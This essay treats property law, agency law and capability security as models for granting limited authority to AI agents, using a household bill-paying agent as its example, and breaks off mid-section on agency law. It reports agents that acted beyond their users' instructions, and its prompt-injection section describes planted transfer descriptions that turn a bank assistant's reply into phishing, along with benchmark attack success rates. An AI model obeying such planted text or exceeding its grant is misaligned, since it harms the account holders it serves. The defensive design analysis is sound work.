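# Splitting ownership from use: property law, agency law and capability security as models for delegating authority to AI agents

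## What it means to hand authority to an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a browser, a mail program or a connection to a bank. It can do little for a person without permission to act on that person's accounts and files. How much permission to give, in what form, and how to revoke it are old questions in computer security and law. AI agents have made these questions urgent for ordinary users, because the quickest way to equip an agent for a task is to give it access to a whole account, even though most tasks need only a small part of that access.

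Suppose a household keeps missing its bills, and one member tells an AI agent to prevent any more late fees. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues discuss such an agent in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group. Their agent is meant to pay each bill the day before it falls due, so it needs to read the bills, see the balance and pay the payees. But with the householder's bank username and password, it could also borrow, move the savings into shares or close the account. Bucci and colleagues imagine an agent that puts the money into a risky venture or a cryptocurrency of its own invention.

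Customers of large American banks already hand their logins to AI agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and other banks were racing to contain the risks. In many of the cases, she explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, customers give a username or password to an AI agent that the bank has not vetted, which violates the bank's terms of service. Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, adds that some of these agents acted independently of their users' instructions. That claim comes from sources at the banks, who have their own reasons to dislike the practice.

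The householder is the principal, the person on whose behalf the AI agent acts. (Computer security uses "principal" more loosely, for any identity that can hold permissions.) The resource owner is whoever controls the thing acted on, and here there are two. The householder controls the money, and the bank controls the website and sets the terms for using it. The third parties are the electricity company and the landlord, who receive payments, and anyone who might email the household something that looks like a bill.

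### Who is asking, and what they may do

Before acting on a request, a bank must establish who is making it (authentication) and what that party may do (authorization). *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines the two terms in roughly this way. An ordinary login page combines the two steps. The bank treats anyone who types the right password as the account holder and lets them do everything the account holder may do. Bucci and colleagues trace much of the trouble with AI agents to this habit of deciding access by identity. They would have the bank require proof that the particular request is authorized.

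The usual way of setting out who may do what is the access matrix, which Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described for the operating systems of the time. Each row stands for a party, each column for a resource, and each cell lists the operations that the party may perform on the resource. A permission is one entry in one cell. A careful householder might draw up this matrix:

| | Mailbox with bills | Checking account | Payee list | Savings and investments |
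|---|---|---|---|---|
| Householder | read, send, delete | see balance, pay anyone, borrow, close | read, change | see, buy, sell, withdraw |
| AI agent | read | see balance, pay listed payees | read | none |
| Electricity company | deliver mail | none | none | none |

In a large system nearly all the cells are empty, so nobody stores the full grid. One option is to store each column with its resource, as an access-control list. The checking account's list would show four operations for the householder and two for the AI agent. Another option is to store each row with the party it describes, as a set of unforgeable entries that Lampson calls capabilities. Capability security builds on this second option.

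Roles and tokens are other ways to record the same information. A role is a named row that several people can occupy. A property management firm could define "bill payer" once and assign it to each new clerk. This saves work, but it gives every clerk the permissions a typical bill payer needs, regardless of the day's task. A token is a string that a program sends with its request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the web standard for giving one application limited access to an account held elsewhere, describes an access token as a string denoting a specific scope (the limits on what the holder may do) and lifetime. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. That server issues a token to the printing service, and the photo site checks the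 token before releasing any pictures. The printing service never sees her password. A bank could do the same for the household with a token that lets its holder see the balance and pay listed payees for the next ninety days.

An access matrix records permissions at one moment, and some operations change it. Lampson therefore included entries such as "owner" in the cells, which let a party add permissions for others. He also gave each permission a marker that determines whether its holder may copy it to someone else. He observed that without this marker, nobody could stop an untested program from giving access away.

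### Permission and authority

The AI agent in the table may pay only the payees on a list, which it may read but not change. Suppose the householder gets tired of typing in account numbers and lets the agent change the list as well. Each permission still looks modest on its own, but together they let the agent pay anyone, because it can add any payee to the list.

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do to the things it can reach directly, while authority covers every effect it can bring about, directly or through others. In the paper's example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice is willing to send Bob copies of the text. Bob therefore has authority to read the file without having permission. His authority depends on Alice's behavior as well as on the permissions, so inspecting his own permissions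 won't reveal it.

The household's mailbox is a less obvious case. If the bank sends its password-reset links to the same address as the bills, an AI agent that is allowed to read the mailbox for bills can also obtain the bank login, and with it every permission in the householder's row. A grant (the act by which a principal gives part of its authority to an AI agent under stated conditions) can therefore give the agent much more authority than its terms state. Anyone who drafts one has to check what further access the permission in each cell makes possible.

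### Least privilege

The bank login breaks a rule from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was that a program that goes wrong can do no more harm than its permissions allow. They also argued that the rule leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a permission, because fewer programs held it. Their example from outside computing is the military's need-to-know rule.

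Another principle in the same paper, fail-safe defaults, is that access should depend on explicit permission, with refusal as the default. The householder should therefore list what the AI agent may do. If she forgets to include the water company, the agent cannot pay the water bill, and the household soon finds out. If she instead allows everything except a list of forbidden actions, such as taking out loans or dealing in shares, the agent can do anything she forgot to forbid, and she may not notice until the money has gone.

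Miller and Shapiro point out that Saltzer and Schroeder's wording of the principle of least privilege could mean least permission or least authority, and that the two differ enormously. Read access to one mailbox is about as little permission as a bill-paying AI agent could hold, but the reset links sent there may give it authority over the whole account. The least-authority reading is the one that protects the household, though it is much harder to check.

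Ordinary software has never followed the principle closely. Miller and Shapiro give the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. On the common operating systems of their day, it ran with all of its user's authority, so it could have searched the user's email for information to sell without breaking any of the system's rules. This usually did no harm because Solitaire's programmers had written it only to play cards. Users can't count on an AI agent's behavior being limited in that way.

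### Delegation and impersonation

Two grants can allow exactly the same operations but differ in how access can be revoked and uses attributed. Bucci and colleagues give the example of a night club where each member gets in with their own secret code. A member lets a friend in by sharing their code. The member then can't shut the friend out without changing the code and giving up their own use of it, and the club can't tell which of the two came in on a given night. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation. Delegation would require that the friend's access be separately revocable and that the club be able to attribute each visit to the person who made it.

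A shared bank password fails both tests. Suppose the householder finds a $900 payment that she does not recognize. The bank's records show her own login, so she cannot tell from them whether she made the payment, the AI agent made it, or somebody stole the password from the AI agent's files. To stop the AI agent, she has to change the password, which also locks out the budgeting app and anyone else using it. Hardt lists this difficulty with revocation among the reasons for OAuth. A shared password also gives the outside application far more access than it needs, with no way to limit how long the access lasts. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form, and a break-in at any one application exposes everything the password protects.

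*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a later extension of the standard, separates the question of whether an agent impersonates someone from the question of how much it is allowed to do. When A impersonates B, a service that receives the request cannot distinguish A from B, even if the token limits A to one operation or a single use. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity and identifies itself to the service as acting for B, and the token can name them both. A token that allowed only balance checks, but presented the AI agent to the bank as the householder, would therefore still let the agent impersonate her. In terms of the matrix, an impersonating agent uses the householder's row, while delegation gives the agent its own row, which she can edit or delete without changing hers.

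### Steps chosen at run time

A conventional bill-payment program follows steps that a programmer wrote, whereas an AI agent works towards the householder's goal by choosing steps as it goes. The language model reads the householder's instruction, a description of the available tools and the results so far, then produces the next action, such as opening a message or requesting a payment. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to what the model reads next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that different routes to the same goal can use different resources, and that permission for one route may not cover another. If the rent is due and the balance is short, an agent might remind the householder, sell some shares or take out a loan. Each is a way to avoid the late fee, and a bank login permits them all. Because the agent chooses its steps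 as it works, it is also hard to list in advance the permissions it will need.

The same loop leaves the AI agent open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. The model takes in the householder's request and the text of an incoming bill as one sequence of words, and it cannot reliably tell commands from data. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) demonstrates an attack on the assistant of a large European digital bank. The attacker sends the victim €0.02 and writes instructions into the description field of the transfer. When the victim later asks the assistant for recent transactions, the assistant fetches them, and the planted text turns its reply into a convincing phishing message. Vissers and Van hamme work for a firm that sells protection against such attacks, but the attacker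 only needs to make an ordinary bank transfer. Other attackers try to obtain payments directly. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into paying in cryptocurrency.

The success rate of such attacks varies greatly by model. On the legal-work tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), injected instructions succeeded in 66.2% of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 9.5% of attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, each running in its maker's own agent software. In *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, a language model judged 19.6% of attacked runs across the tested models to be compromised, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but a failure rate of one in ten would still be alarming for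 an agent reading a mailbox that any stranger can write to.

The householder cannot solve this by telling the AI agent to ignore what outsiders write, since the amount and the due date come from outsiders. Zhou and Zhang instead let information inform a decision without granting any authority. A bill may supply the amount, for example, but it cannot approve a new payee. Stating this rule in the prompt is weak protection, because the model that has to obey it is the same model that the attacker is trying to redirect. South and colleagues describe a user booking a flight, who could paste card details into the conversation and ask the AI agent to keep to a budget. They recommend that a booking service hold the card securely and enforce a spending limit, which no change in the model's behavior can raise. The household equivalent is a bank that refuses payments to anyone not on the list. The bank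 would then block a payment to a criminal's account number on a forged bill, even if the AI agent believed the bill was real. The AI agent might still overpay the real electricity company, so the grant also needs a cap on amounts.

### Granting some rights and keeping the rest

These considerations lead to a design model that treats authority over an account, a file or a fund as a bundle of separable rights to see it, use it, spend from it, change it, pass it on or dispose of it. The principal grants the AI agent the rights that the task needs, under stated limits, and keeps the rest, including the right to decide anything the grant doesn't settle (residual control). Some products already work partly this way. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that the brokerage Robinhood offers accounts for AI agents that isolate a sum of money, set limits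 and include a kill switch, although the customer carries the risk. Property law has long divided rights in one thing among several people, agency law has long bound a legal agent (a person or firm empowered to act for another) to a purpose, and capability-based security has long built such limits into software. We can ask four questions of each field: how to split authority into parts, limit the part that the principal grants, revoke it, and audit what the AI agent did with it.

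## Property as a set of separable rights, and the limits on splitting them

A house can have an owner, a tenant, a bank that holds a mortgage on it and a neighbor who may drive across its yard. Each has only some of the rights over the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004, revised January 2026) defines property broadly, as the rules that govern who can access and control material resources and other valuable things. Lawyers have been dividing that control for centuries. They have precise names for the parts and standard ways of combining them, but they still disagree about how far ownership should be divided.

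### Claims, privileges, powers and immunities

When someone says she has a right to her savings, a right to look at them and a right to move them, she may mean something different each time. Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, distinguished four relations that lawyers had all called "rights". Each relation holds between two parties, so it has a correlative, which is the other party's position. It also has an opposite, which is the position of someone who lacks it.

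| A has | Meaning | B then has (correlative) | Without it, A has (opposite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a claim | B must do something for A, or refrain from something | a duty | a no-right |
| a privilege | A has no duty to B to refrain from the act | a no-right | a duty |
| a power | A can change a legal relation of B's | a liability | a disability |
| an immunity | B cannot change a legal relation of A's | a disability | a liability |

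"Liability" here means exposure to a change that someone else can make, and need not involve debt. Hohfeld illustrates the scheme with land. If X owns a field, he has a claim that Y stay off it, and Y has a duty to do so. X also has the privilege of entering the field, which means only that he owes Y no duty to keep out. X has the power to sell the field, and because Y has no power to sell it, X has an immunity against Y.

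A person can have a privilege to do something without having a claim against others who interfere. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but they don't promise to leave him alone. He wrongs nobody by eating it, and an owner who stops him by holding on to the dish doesn't wrong him. A bank that tolerates logins by AI agents, without undertaking to support them, gives its customers a similar privilege. If the bank redesigns its login page and a customer's agent fails to pay the rent as a result, the customer may have no claim against the bank.

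Powers and privileges also come apart. Hohfeld describes a landowner who has promised Y not to sell to Z. The landowner still has the power to sell to Z, but he now owes Y a duty not to use it. Something similar happens when the householder gives an AI agent her bank login and tells it never to borrow. She has withheld her leave, but the login still lets the AI agent apply for a loan. A limit at the bank would make the application impossible. (Hohfeld is careful to separate the physical ability to do an act from the legal power to change someone's position by doing it. Whether an unauthorized loan would bind the householder is a question for agency law.)

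The householder starts with an immunity against most of the world, since neither the electricity company nor her neighbor can move her money. Hohfeld observes that someone who appoints a legal agent to sell a particular piece of property exchanges immunity for liability for that piece. He adds that a debtor can be exposed to a sheriff's sale for some belongings and immune for others. A grant can likewise expose one account and leave the rest immune. Whether the principal can revoke the grant is a separate matter. Someone who offers to sell land can normally withdraw the offer, but someone who has sold an option on it is bound until the agreed period ends. Anyone drafting a grant should therefore state that the principal keeps the power to revoke it, rather than leave readers to infer this from her ownership of the account.

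### What owners have, and what users have

Hohfeld's relations can describe a debt or a libel as easily as a house. In 1961 the legal scholar A. M. Honoré listed what an owner in particular usually has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* gives his eleven "standard incidents" in roughly these terms:

- possession: exclusive physical control of the thing
- use: exclusive, open-ended personal use of it
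- management: deciding who may use it, and how
- income: the fruits, rents and profits that come from possessing, using and managing it
- capital: consuming, wasting or destroying all or part of it
- security: immunity from others taking over the ownership
- transmissibility: transferring ownership to someone else
- absence of term: an entitlement that continues over time, with no fixed end
- no harmful use: a bar on using the thing in ways that harm others
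- liability to execution: losing the thing to pay debts or in insolvency
- residuary character: getting full ownership back when other people's entitlements, such as a lease, run out

Two of Honoré's incidents are burdens. Most later theorists dropped one of them, the bar on harmful use, because everyone has a duty not to harm others whether they own anything or not. Honoré's list describes the ordinary case, and a person can hold some incidents without the rest. The bill-paying AI agent needs a small part of "capital", because paying a bill uses up money, and almost nothing else, so income, management and transmissibility stay with the householder.

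Each incident also contains several of Hohfeld's relations. *'Standard Jural Relations of Ownership'*, which combines the two schemes, treats the whole bundle as rights, privileges, powers and immunities, each with its correlative. Management, for example, includes a power to give other people privileges, so ticking a checkbox labeled "manage account" can give an agent the power to let others use the account.

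*Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992) gives a shorter list, drawn from the study of fisheries. Access is the right to enter a defined physical property. Withdrawal is the right to take the resource's products, such as fish. Management is the right to regulate how people use the resource and to transform it by making improvements. Exclusion is the right to decide who has access and how they may transfer that right. Alienation is the right to sell or lease the management and exclusion rights.

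The five rights are independent in principle, but fishers often hold them in four cumulative bundles. An "authorized user" has access and withdrawal. Alaska's salmon fishers, for example, may sell their permits to one another but don't make the rules of the fishery. A "claimant" also has management. The net fishers of Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have agreed where crews may set their nets but cannot decide who enters the grounds. A "proprietor" adds exclusion. On the Newfoundland coast, local committees assign places for cod traps by a lottery that only local fishers may enter, and the fishers can't sell this control. An "owner" adds alienation, as in Mexico's Ascension Bay, where members of a lobster cooperative sell and barter their individual fishing areas.

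Schlager and Ostrom regard the step from authorized user to claimant as crucial, because a claimant helps write the rules that an authorized user only follows. An AI agent that can see the balance and pay listed payees is an authorized user. It would be helping to write the rules if the householder let it edit the payee list, raise its own payment cap or admit a second AI agent to the account. A designer who can't predict every step of a task can still withhold every rule-making right.

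### Standard ways to part use from ownership

Owners usually choose among established forms, each of which settles several questions together, rather than assembling rights one at a time. A license is permission to do something that would otherwise be a trespass, such as entering a shop. An easement is a lasting right to make one particular use of someone else's land. A lease gives a tenant possession for a period. Usufruct, a form from Roman law, lets one person use another's property and take its fruits, provided they preserve the property itself. In a bailment, one person holds another's goods for a purpose, as a dry cleaner holds a coat. In a trust, a trustee holds and manages property for the benefit of others.

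The table gives the usual position under each form, though details vary by country and the terms of the deal. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot be a tenant or a trustee. The last column describes similar arrangements for the household's bills.

| Form | Who may use | Who may exclude | Who takes the yield | Who may pass it on | Who may end it | Household counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
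| License | licensee, as permitted | owner | owner, unless agreed otherwise | usually nobody | owner, usually at any time | AI agent reads the mailbox until the householder cancels |
| Easement | holder, for the named use; owner, for the rest | owner, but not against the holder | owner | holder, often only along with the holder's own land | holder; the owner alone cannot | budgeting service sees the balance, even after the account passes to a relative |
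| Lease | tenant | tenant, largely even against the owner | tenant, during the term | tenant, unless the lease forbids it | either side, as agreed; otherwise it expires | AI agent alone draws on a separate bills account for ninety days |
| Usufruct | holder, who must preserve the property | holder | holder | holder may often let someone else exercise it | it expires at the holder's death or an agreed date | AI agent pays bills from the interest on savings and leaves the savings whole |
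| Bailment | custodian, for the agreed purpose | custodian, against strangers | usually owner | custodian, with the owner's consent | owner, or completion of the purpose | AI agent holds a prepaid card for one bill |
| Trust | trustee, for the beneficiaries | trustee | beneficiaries | trustee may sell the property within the terms; beneficiaries may often transfer their interest | whoever has that power under the terms; sometimes a court | a firm holds the bill money, and its AI agent pays from it for the household |

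A license suits an unproven AI agent well because the householder can cancel it whenever she likes. An easement would be a poor choice because it would remain in force even if she changed her mind. A lease addresses interference. If the householder and the agent both spend from one account, she may buy a sofa with money the agent has set aside for rent. A separate account prevents this but leaves her less free to step in.

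None of the forms gives an owner much information about what the other party has done. A land register records who holds an easement, but not how often the neighbor drove across the land. Property law is a good model for splitting, limiting and ending rights, but someone who wants an audit trail for an AI agent will need a different model.

Programmers have tended to borrow from contract law. In "design by contract", a method of writing software, a client program must meet set conditions when it calls a server program, and the server must meet other conditions by the time it finishes. In *Rights, Remedies, and Security Models*, Szabo suggests that a permission between programs is more like an easement or license. Contractual rights and duties belong to particular persons, whereas property law can attach them to a thing. In his example, Alice gives her neighbor Bob a permanent right to drive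 over her land to the highway. If Bob sells his land, the buyer gets the right of way, and if Alice sells hers, the buyer must honor it. Alice's land corresponds to the server and Bob's to the client. Szabo describes a license as an easement that the owner can revoke. A token that lets an AI agent see a bank balance until the householder cancels it fits that description.

Szabo notes a weak point in the comparison. If a program passes on a capability and keeps no copy, it resembles a person assigning an easement. If it keeps a copy, two programs hold the same right, and such sharing is unusual and troublesome in law outside copyright. Yet an AI agent that asks a second AI agent for help would normally keep its own access. Contract law has a better rule for this case, since a person who delegates a duty is still responsible for its performance. Enforcement also differs, because Alice can sue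 a trespasser who has already crossed her land, while a server can refuse an unauthorized request. Szabo considers refusal far more efficient where it works, but it works for a much narrower range of disputes.

### Property as a law of things

Rights in a house can be divided in so many ways that ownership can seem to be only a loose collection of rights, which lawyers call a bundle of sticks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, a person's property is just the sum of the entitlements the law grants in the particular case. If several people hold rights in one resource, it is pointless to ask who really owns it. Supporters cite Hohfeld's analysis, the variety of things people now own (airwaves, brand names, fishing rights) and the room the theory leaves for taxes and environmental rules. Opponents reply that owning an umbrella or a car means much the same thing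 almost everywhere. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, called property "sole and despotic dominion", but the same book describes many overlapping rights to fish, graze animals and dig peat.

Smith (2012), in *Property as the Law of Things*, accepts that the bundle of rights accurately describes who can do what to whom, but denies that anyone could build a property system by listing those rights. A complete list would have to cover every use of every feature of a thing, for every pair of people, and would take far more work to draw up than it was worth. Property law instead starts with a boundary around a thing and a simple instruction to everyone but the owner to keep off, a strategy Smith calls exclusion. Where exclusion works badly, as with smells that drift across a fence, courts and legislatures add rules for particular uses, which he calls governance.

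Smith argues that defining a thing, carving out specific rights and leaving the rest with the owner takes less effort than listing every right and then gathering most of them into a remainder. For example, someone crossing a parking lot has to know only that a parked car isn't hers, not who owns it, whether a lender has a claim on it or where the owner plans to drive. The owner, meanwhile, may use the car in ways nobody has listed.

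The householder therefore controls the bank account by default, and the AI agent's rights are exceptions to that control. She keeps the right to every operation the grant doesn't mention, as residual control requires. Exclusion can also work inside a grant. If she moves $2,000 into a separate account with no overdraft and lets the AI agent pay bills from it, she doesn't have to foresee whether it will pay weekly, split an invoice or settle a bill early. The separate account limits her loss, but it doesn't ensure that the AI agent spends the $2,000 well. Robinhood's brokerage accounts for AI agents follow the same pattern.

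Smith (2023), in *Entitlements to Things in a Complex World*, also disputes the assumption that people can add or remove one stick without affecting the others. If the rights interact, a change that improves one of them may make the whole arrangement worse. In his example, a landowner who lets someone in to pick berries will find it harder to stop that person from taking small game, because the person's presence on the land no longer shows that anything is wrong. Similarly, once the AI agent may open messages in a mailbox to look for bills, an opened message is no longer a sign of misuse, even if it contained a password-reset link.

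Smith's remedy is to group rights that interact strongly into modules and limit the connections between modules, as car designers keep the brakes largely separate from the fuel injection. The householder could have her bills sent to an address used only for bills, and pay them from an account that holds only the money for them. Two broad permissions over that address and account would probably protect her better than twenty narrow ones over her main mailbox and main account.

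Smith has critics even among those who agree that property concerns things. Merrill, his frequent co-author, responds in *Property as Modularity* and is largely positive but has reservations. Schroeder and Carlson (2025), in *Property and Information*, share Smith's dislike of the bundle but doubt his explanation. They argue that a theory built on the cost of information can explain how owners keep things but not how they sell them. They add that announcing ownership is a sunk cost, since an owner who has acquired land doesn't have to keep telling the world about it. That seems a fair point about land, but a digital grant has a recurring cost because the bank has to check it again whenever the AI agent uses it, though a computer does most of the checking.

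### A closed list of forms

Two people may contract about almost anything, but courts will enforce a right as property only if it fits one of a limited number of standard forms. An English court said in 1834 that owners could not attach new kinds of rights to property at their "fancy or caprice". Lawyers in civil-law systems call this principle the *numerus clausus*, or closed number. Merrill and Smith (2000), in *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property*, found that common-law courts follow it too, without naming it. The basic forms for land are the fee simple (full ownership), the defeasible fee simple (which can end if a stated event occurs), the life estate and the lease. If the parties invent something else, a court will generally treat it as the nearest recognized form.

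Merrill and Smith justify these limits by the burden that unusual property rights place on strangers. A contract mainly affects the people who sign it, and they can read it, but a property right binds everyone who later buys the thing, lends against it or might trespass on it. An unusual right gives all these people more to check, and its inventors have little reason to care because the checking falls to others. If a million households each wrote their own terms for an AI agent, every bank would have to interpret them, and a landlord who received the rent might have to wonder whether the payment would stand.

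The principle leaves more freedom than it first appears to. Merrill and Smith note that it restricts the legal type of a right but not the size of the plot or the price. Smith adds that the forms can be combined like LEGO bricks. An owner can leave land to one person for life, then to another for life, then to a third outright, using only two forms. A permission system could similarly offer a few standard operations, let principals choose the payees, amounts and dates, and allow grants within grants.

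Trusts allow unusual terms in another way. A trust can contain almost any instructions to the trustee, but the beneficiaries often cannot enforce their interests against an outsider who had no notice of them. The householder and the company behind her AI agent could likewise agree on elaborate rules between themselves, as long as the bank has to check only a simple outer limit.

Computers weaken the argument that unusual property rights burden strangers, who have to work out what those rights are. Smith names land registers and new communication technology as alternatives to a closed list of permitted rights, and he treats the best mix of standard forms and public notice as an empirical question. If a token states that its holder may pay five named payees up to $400 each before March 1, the bank's server can check every payment against those terms with almost no effort, but only because its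 programmers have already defined "payee" and "up to". The server can't evaluate a condition such as "unless the landlord is being difficult about repairs" if a householder adds one. Machine-readable terms therefore make unusual combinations of familiar conditions easy to check, but help much less with new kinds of condition.

Someone still has to decide which terms are familiar. Chang and Smith note that in both civil and common law, the closed list leaves changes to the legislature, though they also examine how custom creates new forms. Standards groups and large platforms have much of that role for digital permissions, and a small developer with a sensible new kind of limit may have to wait for them to adopt it.

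Faster checking by banks doesn't help the householder understand what she is granting. Render, writing in the *Tennessee Law Review*, defends the closed list by arguing that standard forms help people understand risks. She attributes the 2007 collapse of the American housing market largely to a failure to see how destructive complexity can be in interests that are easily transferred. The crash had many causes, so it is weak evidence that standard forms improve understanding, and she was not studying permission screens. Still, many of the people who misjudged those interests were professionals with money at stake, and a householder setting up a bill-paying agent will have less time and expertise than they did.

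Standard forms can confuse people too. Merrill and Smith report the complaint that the closed list is a trap for the badly advised, who may find that a court has fitted their deal to a form they never intended, while people with good lawyers can nearly always get what they want from the list. A permission menu could produce the same division between experts and everyone else. The problem is worse when permissions interact, because a householder who understands every item on a menu may still miss what two of them allow together, as with the editable payee list. A menu of a few complete arrangements, such as "pay these bills from this account, up to this amount", would at least spare her from working out the combinations.

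### Too many vetoes

The closed list restricts the kinds of right that can exist, but not the number of people who can hold rights in one thing. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (Heller, 1998) examines what happens when too many of those people can block its use. It begins with a puzzle from post-Soviet Moscow, where storefronts stood empty while kiosks on the street outside were full of goods. In a commons, many people have the privilege of using a resource and nobody can exclude anyone, so they tend to overuse it. Heller defines an anticommons as the reverse case, in which many owners can each exclude the others from a scarce resource and nobody has an effective privilege of use, so the resource tends to go to waste. He warned that gathering the scattered rights into something usable can be "brutal and slow".

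Sawers challenges this evidence directly in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons*, arguing that there was no kiosk paradox because small informal traders are common across poor countries. He attributes the Moscow kiosks to scarce credit and weak institutions. Retailers couldn't borrow the money to expand into empty premises, and corruption and tax avoidance encouraged them to stay small. If he is right, Moscow is a poor example of an anticommons, but the logic of multiple vetoes doesn't depend on that example.

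Suppose each rent payment needs approval from the householder, her partner, the bank's fraud checks and the company that runs the AI agent. Each check is reasonable on its own. But if each one independently lets a legitimate payment through on time in 95% of cases, all four do so in only about 81% (0.95⁴), and nearly one rent payment in five is late. The household hired the agent to prevent late payments, and the household would also have to deal with a stream of approval requests.

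Limits and vetoes both reduce what an AI agent can do, but a cap of $400 per payee restricts every payment without anyone having to act at the time, while a veto depends on someone being awake and paying attention. If a veto is necessary, as it might be for a new payee, the grant should name one person to decide and state what happens if she doesn't answer.

### The copied file

When a lease ends, the tenant moves out and the landlord has the house back. Suppose the householder lets her AI agent read last year's tax return to estimate her next tax payment, and later cancels the permission. The agent can no longer open the file, but a copy may survive in its saved notes or in the logs of the company that runs it. She had the tax return all along, so there is nothing to hand back, but she has not regained the control she had over its contents.

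Hohfeld's distinctions help explain what has gone wrong. He observed that many legal words, such as "transfer", first applied to physical things. A man who has transferred his watch may have handed it over, or may have passed on his legal interest while the watch stayed in his pocket. "Revocation" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean ending a legal right or getting the thing back. The householder can end the company's privilege of using the information and may be able to impose a duty to delete it. When a tenancy ends, the owner usually gets the house back too, and can see whether the tenant has left. But the householder can have a valid claim to have a file deleted and no way of telling whether the company has complied.

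Other parts of the property model also fit information badly. Honoré's first incident, exclusive physical control, ends when someone else has a copy. Withdrawal in Schlager and Ostrom's fisheries leaves fewer fish, but an AI agent can withdraw the contents of a file without changing it. In Smith's example, a thief sells a stolen diamond and wins money by betting the cash at the races. The victim can try to recover the diamond or pursue the winnings, but a householder whose tax return has leaked may not know that there is anything to pursue.

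Smith concedes that information is hard to treat as a thing, because violations have no simple sign comparable to stepping over a boundary. Conditions on information can also clash when someone combines it. He mentions open licenses that require any work incorporating the licensed material to carry the same terms. If two components have such licenses with different terms, nobody can satisfy both. An AI agent that summarizes a tax return, a bank statement and a partner's medical bill, each with its own restrictions, could produce a page that nobody may use, which would be a small anticommons. Such problems support the legal scholar Christina Mulligan's view, reported in Written Description's *Mulligan Numerus Clausus for IP* (2012), that the case for a closed list of forms is even stronger for intellectual property than for land.

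Money is almost as hard to recover as information. Smith notes that a person who receives cash can get good title to it even from a thief, which makes cash so easy to use. But the householder can cap a payment in advance and know the most she can lose. The equivalent precaution for the tax return is to limit what the AI agent reads. Her tax software could send it only the figure it needs, and her bank could tell it whether the account will cover the rent without revealing the balance. Once the AI agent has read the whole document, she has to rely on restrictions on how it uses and shares what it knows, which are much harder to enforce than limits on access.

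## Agency law: authority bounded by purpose

Property law governs what people may do with a thing, but mostly not why they do it. A tenant may use the living room to sleep, paint or play chess. A legal agent has less freedom, because the principal grants authority so that the legal agent can pursue the principal's aims. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that a legal agent may use a power for a narrower range of purposes than he could. Someone given a bank login to pay the household's bills could use it to pay for almost anything, but may use it only for those bills.

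The standard summary of American agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it, though it is not a statute. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. Both must be persons, so suppose for now that the householder hires a human assistant and tells him to pay the bills and make sure there are no more late fees.

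### Actual authority

Actual authority depends on the dealings between the principal and the legal agent. Under the American Law Institute's rule, the assistant has actual authority if he reasonably believes, when he acts, that the householder wants him to take that action, based on what she has said or done. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, a teaching text, divides this rule into two tests, whether the belief is reasonable and whether it rests on the principal's own words or conduct. If a salesman assures the assistant that the householder would love a new sofa, that assurance fails the second test and gives him no actual authority to buy it.

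The assistant has express authority to do what the householder tells him to do, such as paying the electricity bill. He also has implied authority to do whatever is necessary or incidental to her objectives. In Open Casebook's *Agency*, a person told to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline at the principal's expense, but not a gaming system. The assistant may likewise open the household's bills and phone the electricity company about a missing invoice, although the householder mentioned neither.

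An agent who knows what the principal means by a phrase must follow that meaning. Otherwise, the agent must read it as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the circumstances at the time. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an employer who hands her assistant a document at 3 p.m. that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. She says it is urgent and picks up the phone before he can ask anything. He sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the Postal Service $75. Desai and Riedl think he probably had implied authority to choose the most expensive service because she stressed urgency and set no budget.

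A legal agent's own understanding can also narrow her authority. In an Open Casebook example, a photographer's business manager may endorse and deposit checks but understands that she may not make other agreements for him. A magazine sends a check stating on the back that endorsement releases all claims against the magazine. Although depositing checks is her job, the manager doesn't believe she may give up the photographer's claims, so she has no actual authority to do so. An AI agent that has to click "I agree" to reach a payment page is in a similar position, because a permitted step also requires a commitment it isn't authorized to make.

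### Apparent authority

Suppose a $600 electricity bill is due tomorrow, the late fee is $25, and the checking account is short. The electricity company offers a plan of twelve monthly payments of $58, or $696 in total, and the assistant accepts. This avoids the late fee, so he has done what the householder literally asked, but he has spent $96 of her money to save $25.

The principal never told her agent to accept a payment plan, so he has no express authority for it. He probably has no implied authority either, because a reasonable person would assume she wanted to avoid late fees in order to save money, and he could have called her. He might have implied authority if she had told him that another late payment would ruin her mortgage application.

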